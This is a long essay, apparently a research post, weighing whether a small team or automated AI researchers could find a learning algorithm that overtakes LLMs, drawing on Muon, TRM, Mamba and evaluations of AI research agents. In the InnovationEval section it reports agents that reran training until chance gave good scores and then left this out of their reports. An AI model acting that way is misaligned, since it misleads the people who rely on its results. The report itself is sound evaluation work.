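The high figures include data, post-training or growing compute. The estimates that leave these out and start after the Transformer are all below 1.5.

### How large a gain would a bypass need?

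A few inventions mattered greatly, which helps the case for a small team, since one idea can be worth more than years of refinement. But most of the value of those inventions appeared only with a lot of compute, which mostly weakens that case.

Byrnes expects training a human-level AI to take about 1,000 times less compute than training GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was well short of human level in most kinds of work, so his algorithm would have to be more than 1,000 times as compute-efficient as the LLMs of that time. The Transformer is a precedent for a gain that large, at close to the amount of compute he has in mind. Gundlach extrapolates that a 2017-style Transformer with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training data is about 1,300 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM at 1.3×10²² FLOP.

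At 10¹⁵ FLOP, though, the same Transformer has a gain of only about 6. A small team that tested an equally good invention on tiny models would see a useful improvement but could easily miss how much larger the gain would be at scale. The team could check this by training models of several sizes and comparing the slopes. Gundlach's team did its final experiments in three days on eight older GPUs, although it already knew which design would do better.

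Small teams can also now afford compute that was once too expensive for them. At the 2025 price used for Byrnes's estimates, 1.3×10²² FLOP costs about $9,000, and that is enough to test a new algorithm at a scale where the Transformer's advantage is already very large. But a company with 1,000 times more compute would get a gain nearly ten times larger from the same kind of invention, in addition to the advantage of having more compute.

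## What can a small team achieve today without a large computer?

A small team needs compute to discover a new learning algorithm, but the experiments that show it works can be tiny. Profiting from the algorithm may then require an enormous system.

### The price of a discovery

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into developing 36 inventions for pretraining LLMs. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed the inventions used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each invention, he added up the compute for all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison.

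| Invention | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Cost at the 2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 1.8×10¹⁹ | $12 |
| Transformer | 4×10¹⁹ | $27 |
| Rotary position encoding | 9.6×10¹⁹ | $64 |
| FlashAttention, which computes attention with less shuffling of data in memory | 6.2×10²⁰ | $410 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 1.05×10²³ | $70,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9×10²³ | $260,000 |

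The last column uses the same price per operation as the estimates for Byrnes's algorithm. The same computation would have cost more in 2017, when chips were slower and more expensive.

Nine of the 36 inventions took almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics faster, so nobody has to train a model to check that the results are still good. Sixteen of the other 27 would cost less than $10,000 each at this price, and the rest would cost between $44,000 and $260,000 each. Barnett calculated that researchers limited to the compute of GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, could still have made about half of the 36.

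Benefiting from these ideas took far more compute than developing them. OpenAI used about 7,500 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as Google's researchers used for all the experiments in the Transformer paper.

Barnett counted only experiments that made it into a paper, and only inventions that turned out to be useful, which leaves out the compute spent on failures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reported that people who speed up the training of small language models spend most of their time on ideas that fail. But even if the failures used nine times as much compute as the published experiments, the median of the 27 inventions would still cost less than $20,000.

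Two other features of the list matter more for a bypass. Companies made 29 of the 36 inventions and universities made seven, so cheap experiments haven't put outsiders on an equal footing. And some of the inventions that took almost no computation still needed a huge cluster. Researchers tested one of them, a way of splitting a model across many chips, on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. (A team whose algorithm ran on ten chips wouldn't need that invention, though.)

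The compute behind a typical invention has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold, so the typical compute bill nearly doubles every year. Barnett notes that if compute use keeps growing at this rate, the median invention will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would cost $670,000 at the 2025 price. Part of the growth may come from researchers using whatever chips they have. With less compute, they would probably run smaller experiments and give up sooner on ideas that didn't look promising.

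### Muon, a small team's idea that large companies adopted

Keller Jordan and six collaborators developed Muon, an optimizer like AdamW, in 2024. One of the seven supplied most of the GPU time.

Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in large grids of numbers. AdamW adjusts each number separately, based on that number's history, while Muon treats the whole grid as one object. Any change to a grid is a sum of changes in independent directions, and in practice a few of these directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon makes all the directions nearly equally strong. Jordan's team guessed that this helps because the weak directions also contain things the network needs to learn.

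Muon first averages the recent changes, then applies the following formula five times to the strength x of every direction:

> new x = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A direction that starts with a strength of 0.9 ends at 0.68, and one that starts at 0.05 ends at 0.76. The first began 18 times as strong as the second. A GPU can do all this by multiplying matrices, which it does very quickly.

Researchers had been trying to even out the directions since 2015, but a 2022 version did worse than a well-tuned standard optimizer. That version averaged after evening out the directions, and Jordan's team found that averaging first works better.

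The Muon optimizer proved effective in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Researchers have published many optimizers that seemed to beat AdamW, often because the inventors hadn't tuned AdamW properly. In the contest, a new method has to beat the previous record, whose setup somebody else has already worked hard to tune. Muon made training 1.35 times as fast. A Muon step takes a little longer than an AdamW step, so anyone who could make AdamW's steps as good as Muon's could have set a record by switching back. But the next 12 records, by seven different researchers, all kept Muon.

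METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, classified all 77 records that 36 people had set by March 2026 by the source of their ideas. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas they adapted sped it up by another factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented during the contest by another 1.6. Muon accounts for most of that last factor, and the other inventions together sped up training by a factor of only about 1.2.

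*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that almost all of the speedup came from needing less computation, so it should count as real algorithmic progress. That progress has already spread beyond the contest. Karpathy says many of the improvements behind his $73 version of GPT-2 came from the contest (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Does Muon work on large models?

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as they trained larger models on more data. The team of 28, nearly all at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found two causes. Some parameters kept growing until the chips could no longer store them precisely, so the team shrank every parameter slightly at each step. Muon's adjustments were also too small in large grids, because they fall with the square root of the grid's longer side, so the team multiplied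 them by that square root. With both fixes, Muon matched AdamW's performance with about 52% of the training compute.

Several of the largest open models now use Muon. PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used AI software, lists GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu, among them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the model because this makes learning faster and more stable, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further refinement. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) found that Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. However, Nvidia trained its own Nemotron 3 Ultra with AdamW, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026).

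Researchers disagree about the size of the gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the best new optimizers are 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models below a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that decline continued, Muon would have no advantage on the largest models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes the decline to settings that suited small models but not large ones. With settings adjusted for size, it found a steady speedup of about 1.4 times on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Companies keep choosing Muon for expensive training runs, which suggests that the second paper is closer to the truth.

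Very small tests can also understate a new algorithm's advantage. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, on a single GPU. Muon learned more from the same amount of data in all 20 comparisons. But its steps were so slow that AdamW did slightly better on language models in the same amount of time.

Much of this slowness comes from the test's small size. Muon's extra arithmetic, as a share of the other arithmetic in training, is at most five times the network's width divided by the number of tokens per step. This limit was 5 × 768 / 524,288, or 0.7%, in the speedrun, and 5 × 384 / 4,096, or 47%, in the larger of the two language models that Akhtar's team trained. Unoptimized code probably slowed Muon down further. A small team that judged Muon only by its speed on one GPU might have rejected it.

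Seven people found Muon, an improvement that some of the world's largest AI projects now depend on, in a contest where each run took minutes. But they needed a company to make it work at scale. Even if Muon doubles efficiency, that equals only about eight months of ordinary progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Byrnes's algorithm would need to improve efficiency more than 1,000-fold, which is about ten doublings.

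### A tiny network that solves puzzles

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The paper's only author works at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal. TRM has 7 million parameters, nearly 100,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-R1, and it beat most LLMs of the time on the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid changing according to a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

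An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, so one early mistake can ruin it. TRM starts with a complete guess and keeps improving it. It stores the current answer and a separate set of numbers that serve as working notes. A network with only two layers updates the notes six times, then uses them to update the answer. The model runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Training compares the answer with the correct one after each round, so the model learns to improve flawed answers as well as produce good ones.

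| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | Not published | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 in a system built for ARC | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

Training TRM on ARC took about three days on four H100s. That would cost less than $900 at roughly $3 per GPU-hour, the rate Karpathy paid for his version of GPT-2.

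These are impressive results for one person, but the comparison overstates TRM's abilities. The LLMs could also write essays and computer programs, while TRM can only do the kind of puzzle it was trained on. Its training included up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colors swapped or the grid rotated. It also learns a separate code for each puzzle, so it needs more training before it can attempt a new one. The version that solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes in another test. A second version solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus.

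TRM also got worse when it got bigger. Doubling the number of layers, with about the same total computation, cut its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network memorized its 1,000 training puzzles. More data might fix this, but so far there is no sign that someone with a large computer could make TRM much more capable. A year later, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) discusses many variants by other groups and still describes the approach as a way to solve hard puzzles.

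TRM is also a warning to people who look to the brain for ideas, because a brain-inspired design can work for reasons that have little to do with the brain. TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose inventors used two networks running at different speeds and justified this with neuroscience. An independent analysis found that this arrangement raised the ARC score only from 35.7% to 39.0%, while the repeated rounds of correction roughly doubled it, from 19% to 39%. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the second network and the biological justification, trained the model through the whole cycle instead of just its last steps, and raised the Sudoku score from 55% to 87.4%. Byrnes could reply that the original model copied the wrong features of the brain.

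### Rivals to the Transformer

Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM are more general than TRM, and each began with a small group. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, researchers at American universities, introduced Mamba in 2023. Bo Peng, an independent developer, did most of the early work on RWKV. xLSTM comes from the Austrian research group of Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM in the 1990s.

All three try to fix the same weakness. A Transformer compares every word with all the earlier ones, so a text that is ten times longer needs about 100 times as many comparisons. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM instead keep a running summary of fixed size, as older recurrent networks did, so ten times more text takes only ten times more work. In simplified form, each number in the summary changes like this:

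> new value = keep × old value + add × current word

In Mamba, the network calculates "keep" and "add" from the current word, so it can hold on to an important name and let filler words fade. Unlike an ordinary LSTM, it can also process all the words of a training text in parallel, which makes it fast on GPUs.

But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything. In 2024, Nvidia researchers trained Mamba models and a Transformer, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same data. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the Transformer on many tests, but they were worse at copying or looking up details from earlier in a text. A hybrid that was mostly Mamba, with a few attention layers, beat the Transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 tests. Nvidia has since built such hybrids into its Nemotron models.

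Like Muon, Mamba became a useful component in large companies' models. It reduces the computation needed to process long texts. But none of the three designs has clearly shown an advantage over its predecessor that grows with scale, which is what made the Transformer so important. Researchers can also combine these inventions. For instance, *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) puts Mamba layers into TRM.

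### Companies looking for a different way to learn

Muon and Mamba improve the way LLMs already learn. A few new companies say that something more basic is missing.

Richard Sutton, who published the algorithm behind TD-Gammon in 1988, founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. They want to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, whereas the parameters of today's LLMs usually stay fixed after training. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they defend the "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only ever have a rough picture of it and must keep correcting that picture. Sutton estimates that LLMs cover about a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts,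 which is about as much power as a human brain uses and far less than the 700 watts a single H100 GPU can draw.

Little public information is available about Oak Lab's staff and funding, and the 20-watt system is still a goal. The best evidence for the company's approach is a study that Sutton and five colleagues published in 2024, before the company existed. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th because it had gradually lost its ability to learn. The network kept learning when they used continual backpropagation, a method that occasionally resets a very small share of the least useful neurons to random values.

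Sutton now says the ideas behind this method can also cure catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. The 2024 experiment is only weak evidence for this claim, because a network could stay good at learning new tasks while forgetting all the old ones.

Safe Superintelligence has far more money. Ilya Sutskever, a member of the AlexNet team and a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two others in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had about 20 employees. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that AI models generalize dramatically worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever said he had ideas about how to close this gap but wouldn't describe them. He thought an AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which is close to Byrnes's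 range.

Sutskever, like Barnett, distinguished the compute needed for research from the compute needed to build the best system. AlexNet needed two GPUs, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which by his estimate equal about two modern ones. He concluded that research needs a fair amount of compute but not necessarily the most in the world, although more would help in building the best possible system. His argument is reasonable, but through 2025 his company had released no model or research results, so outsiders could judge it only by his reputation.

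Noeri, which two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, launched in November 2026, has raised $110 million. It wants many small models, each adapted to a particular organization or problem, to replace a few giant ones. Clark, in *Import AI 482*, noted that the company gave few technical details. Its announcement lists three lines of research by its own people:

- Test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting its parameters while it works on a problem after release.
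- Self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher and learns from its mistakes in fewer attempts.
- Orchestration, in which a small model directs a team of other models and tools. Noeri says such a team can outperform the best single models at a fraction of the cost.

Noeri has more results than the other two companies, but its approach is the least radical. Its first two methods improve existing models. An orchestrator can take little compute to train and run, but it depends on the abilities of the models it directs, and the best of these models come from large companies.

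At $200,000 for one human lifetime's worth of compute, Noeri could buy about 550 lifetimes if it spent all its money on chips, and Safe Superintelligence could buy about 15,000. If an early brain-like system needed 1,000 lifetimes, as Greenblatt suggested, Safe Superintelligence would be the only one of the three companies that could afford to train it. Its researchers might still count as a small team, but they would be using a large computer.

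### Is there little left to find?

No small team in recent years has demonstrated anything close to a general 1,000-fold gain, perhaps because there is little left to find. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM started from different mathematics and all ended up about level with the Transformer, as one would expect if the Transformer were already near the limit. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours to shorten the record for the best optimizer by just 2%, which also suggests that little is left to find.

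A commenter on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* thought the speedrun was exhausted after a roughly 15-fold improvement, but the improvement has since passed 31-fold. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,500, and that the effort behind a successful contribution has stayed fairly stable since early 2025. At that rate, one person could double the speed again in about seven months, though METR warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

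Less crowded fields can improve even faster. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) introduced a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data. The record training time fell from 74 minutes to 55 seconds on a single GPU, an 81-fold speedup. Some of this speedup probably came from adopting methods that already worked elsewhere, as it did in the early speedrun.

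The other possibility is that nearly everyone has been trying similar ways of learning. Researchers usually train Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM just as they train Transformers, by having them predict the next token of similar text. This shared training may lead to similar performance even if the networks work very differently. If the text or the task is what limits LLMs, a new network design won't help much, and we can infer little about other ways of learning from the tie between these designs.

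The evidence on small teams has the same limitation. Barnett looked only at inventions that went into two LLMs, so his list couldn't contain anything that would replace LLMs. The speedrun fixes the text, the target loss and the chips, so an agent that learned by exploring the world couldn't enter. A newer contest instead fixes the amount of text and lets entrants use much more computing time, which makes different methods worth trying. An algorithm that learned as much from a little data as people do should win it easily.

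Another network design that learns to predict text probably won't bring a 1,000-fold gain. Many capable people have looked, and since the Transformer they have found at most twofold gains, apart from the disputed figures for mixture of experts. Other ways of learning are less explored, but Sutton has worked on learning from experience for more than 40 years, and DeepMind has spent heavily on it for over a decade. Their greatest successes were in games, where a program can practice millions of times. Nobody has yet shown a system that learns a wide range of real-world skills from as little experience as a person needs.

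## Will automated researchers find the next algorithm first?

Automated researchers could also explore other ways of learning. If they find the next algorithm before a small team does, the team won't overtake them. AI systems have already improved many parts of AI, but there is no public record of them inventing a learning algorithm that led to a step change.

### What machines have discovered so far

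For years, researchers have used computers to search for better learning algorithms, and some of the results are in daily use. In 2017, a Google team ran an automated search over formulas for an artificial neuron's output. The best one, called Swish, is now part of SwiGLU, the component that gave a gain of 1.17 in Gundlach's experiments. Other researchers had proposed the same formula without an automated search, so the field would probably have had it anyway.

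AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over whole programs. People supply a working program and a second program that scores it. An LLM suggests changes to the code, the second program scores each new version, and the LLM works from the best versions in the next round. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one of the core calculations in training its Gemini models 23% faster. That calculation is a small part of training, so total training time fell by only 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a famous method from 1969 takes 49. Savings like these are worth a lot to a company of Google's size, but they don't change how Gemini learns.

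DiscoRL is closer to what a bypass would need, because it is a complete rule for learning from reward. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a 2025 Nature paper by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes it. In TD-Gammon, a person decided that each estimate should move toward the next one. In DiscoRL, a second neural network determines how an agent's predictions should change. As the agent plays a game, it makes several predictions, some with no meaning fixed in advance. The second network uses these predictions and the rewards that followed to set a target for each prediction, and the agent adjusts itself toward the targets. An outer loop adjusts the second network so that the agents trained with it earn more reward.

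The team ran this search on 57 Atari games, using about 1,000 cores of Google's AI chips for less than three days. The resulting rule beat all earlier ones on those games. One of these was MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which needed more computing time. The new rule also set a record on 16 games that the search had never used.

DiscoRL is the best evidence that a machine can find a better learning rule than experts can. But people chose the games, the reward and the general form of the rule. DiscoRL also improved on an existing benchmark, Atari, where earlier algorithms were already far better than humans at most games.

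### Agents that choose experiments

Agents built on LLMs can do more of a researcher's job than AlphaEvolve or DiscoRL can. They read papers, form hypotheses, plan experiments and write up the results. Three tests in 2026 of how well they do this produced results that look contradictory at first.

The most favorable result comes from a test of *experimental taste*, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model or adjusting a model to resist hostile prompts, each with data and a scoring program. The model being tested described an experiment in words rather than code, a second agent carried it out on a single H100 chip, and the model read the report and chose the next experiment. It could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

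Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. A model's *compute multiplier* is the chip time the best human attempt at a problem needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. If the best human attempt used 40 hours of chip time and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier would be 2.

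Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3. On average, it needed a bit over 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because the results varied between problems. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since. But the quality of the final result, measured against the expert's, has kept doubling every 14.6 months. Agents are quickly getting better at matching people but more slowly at surpassing them, and a new paradigm depends more on surpassing them.

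The problems were also tidier than real research. In a test on four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring program, so the models had to work out what counted as success. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had still been able to use the scoring program.

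### Did the agents invent anything?

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and sort 540 of the agents' final submissions by how new they were.

| Label | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Tuned | Followed an existing recipe and adjusted its settings |
| Composed | Combined existing components in a way that nobody had published |
| Modified | Changed the structure of at least one existing component |
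| Invented | Added at least one component that didn't exist in the literature |

None of the 540 counted as invented. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts, including ideas that failed or that the agents dropped.

The human experts didn't invent anything either, which makes this less damning than it sounds. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Given forty hours on one chip and a score to improve, sensible people combine things that already work.

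The labels also set a stricter standard than past breakthroughs had to meet. AlexNet would probably count as composed, because almost all of its ingredients already existed. Attention was three years old when Vaswani and colleagues built a network around it. An agent that only combined and modified existing parts could therefore still produce a step change, if it found the right combination and somebody trained the result at the right size. Agents seem to be moving in that direction. Modified submissions were rare from all models before GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, and the best submissions were more often composed or modified than tuned.

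### Rediscovering a human invention

A more direct test is to ask agents for a new training method and compare it with one that people invented. Owen and Bye's test, InnovationEval, used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), published in January 2026, as the human method.

When an LLM learns to program from rewards, it usually gets a single number for each attempt, even when the computer has also printed an error message with details of what went wrong. SDPO uses these messages to have the model teach itself. It shows the model the error message and has it recalculate the probability of each token in its attempt. It then trains the model to give those better-informed probabilities without seeing the message.

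Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours each, or about $7,500 per model at the $2.50 an hour Jaffe and Sherburn used. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Fable 5 achieved none of SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method slowed training, and for the same training time it achieved only 15%, the figure reported in headlines. Sol had probably adapted its method from earlier work.

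Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their notes show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

In this case, the agents lacked both ideas and the skill to make a good one work. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still couldn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial copy of SDPO that it didn't credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The history of Muon suggests that a human team with the right idea would also need the skill to make it work.

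InnovationEval covers only one invention so far, SDPO, which may be unusually hard or easy to rediscover. SDPO is also a smaller advance than a bypass would need, because it improves one stage of LLM training and a bypass needs a method that is better than LLMs altogether.

### Agents that get only a question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the most freedom. They asked agents to write papers good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how the personalities that LLMs adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is being used on a new type of data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team is at Princeton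 University, call this a *shadow evaluation*.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional GPU credit. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections. They found the experiments badly motivated and the writing almost impossible to follow. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

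Most of the engineering went well. The agents repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions on this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents then showed poor judgment. The one working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was disappointing. Within ten hours, each had given up its main goals. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors and never accepted a paper in the agents' own review process, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead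 of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

Abandoning its boldest idea after one weak experiment would be an especially harmful habit for an agent searching for a new paradigm. An agent with this habit would probably have given up on neural networks several times. A 2017-style Transformer has a gain of only about 6 over an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and many good ideas show no gain until someone fixes a detail.

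Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew an AI had written the papers. But both papers also exceeded the conference's length limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

### Why the results fit together

The three tests look less contradictory once we compare how much people had settled in advance.

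| Test | What people supplied | What the agent had to find | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Problem, data and scoring program | The right experiments | 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert |
| InnovationEval | Goal, existing method and benchmark | A new training method | 15% of the human invention's gain |
| Shadow evaluations | A research question | Hypotheses, data, measures and conclusions | 2 out of 6 |

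The agents did worse when people had settled less beforehand. Model age doesn't seem to fully explain this, although the mix of models varied between tests and the two disappointing results came from older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. Its TasteVal multiplier was 0.84, nearly level with the best human expert, but when it was asked to answer an open question in the shadow evaluations, it wrote papers that scored 1 and 2.

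Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same divide in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

In all three tests of AI research, agents had trouble telling real results from chance. In TasteVal, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much a score varies when nothing has changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In InnovationEval, agents made use of lucky results, and in the shadow evaluations they took unlucky ones too seriously. Companies could probably train agents to improve, because it is easy to check whether an agent has repeated an experiment. It is harder to teach an agent when to persist with an idea that isn't working yet, because the right answer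 may not be known for 20 years.

These weaknesses may not last. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Tests also take so long to run that the models in them are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

### What the AI companies report

The companies can see more than outside testers because they have stronger models than the public does and know where their own improvements came from. But their figures mostly measure how much work AI does rather than how much it discovers.

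Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It also counts every kind of research task, so a company where Claude led all the routine experiments and people had all the important ideas might report a very high share.

Google DeepMind has said different things about how much AI speeds up its research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But according to The News International's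 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, said in an interview the following month that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the research problems keep getting harder and AI's help has been making up for that. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

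OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is the most interesting evidence, because it measures results. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, which may well be a step change. If AI agents found the improvements responsible, automated research has already produced a leap. But METR's analysis can't establish the cause, and OpenAI hasn't explained what changed.

An AI agent is unlikely to have been in charge of OpenAI's pretraining research only a few months after the end of 2025, even if the company had a better model in-house than the public ones. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best public models at the end of that year, had a multiplier of only 0.14 on the four TasteVal problems where Jaffe and Sherburn reported it separately, which means it needed about seven times as much compute as an expert to get the same result. A more likely explanation is that people ran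 the research and could get their experiments coded much faster. OpenAI wrote in November that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it doesn't think this has started.

### Are new algorithms like new proofs?

The strongest reason to expect more from AI comes from mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, describes AI proofs as coming "fast and furious", and Google's systems are now finding them too.

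It is unclear whether the same ability extends to finding a new learning algorithm. A computer can check a proof with certainty, but to test a learning algorithm, researchers have to decide what "better" means and train networks, and the results depend partly on chance.

Proof checkers also accept clumsy proofs. The first version of the Riemann proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and it was as valid as a short one would have been. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines within days. A learning algorithm 200 times longer than necessary, by contrast, might be too slow to test. But the episode also shows that AI can very quickly simplify a clumsy but working solution. If someone had a brain-like algorithm that was correct but far too slow to use, agents might make it practical much sooner than people could.

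The search for an algorithm would become more like the search for a proof if somebody found a good way to score candidate algorithms. DiscoRL succeeded because a game score measures exactly how well an agent has learned. The variant of the NanoGPT contest that limits the amount of text could provide another such score. The score could reward steeper improvement across several network sizes, to avoid missing an algorithm that works only at scale. Agents already beat experts at improving a defined score, and a small team could define this one as easily as a large company could.

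Agents can't yet predict experiment results well enough to skip most of the failures, so whoever has more chips can test more ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between a simple guess (the same score as last time) and the best prediction that chance variation allows. At the current pace, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

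### Would large companies switch in time?

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that large companies will find the next paradigm soon after they need it. He thinks past paradigms mattered because they allowed scaling to continue after an older method had stopped making good use of extra compute. While LLMs keep improving, a leading company has little reason to risk its money on something else. If scaling stopped working, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while the companies tried all the proposals they already had. One of them would work, and progress would continue from about where it had stopped.

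A company that adopted a new paradigm could also scale it up quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building up to large scale. Now they have the data centers. By 2030, any leading company willing to bet on a new method could give it enough compute for a network the size of a human brain.

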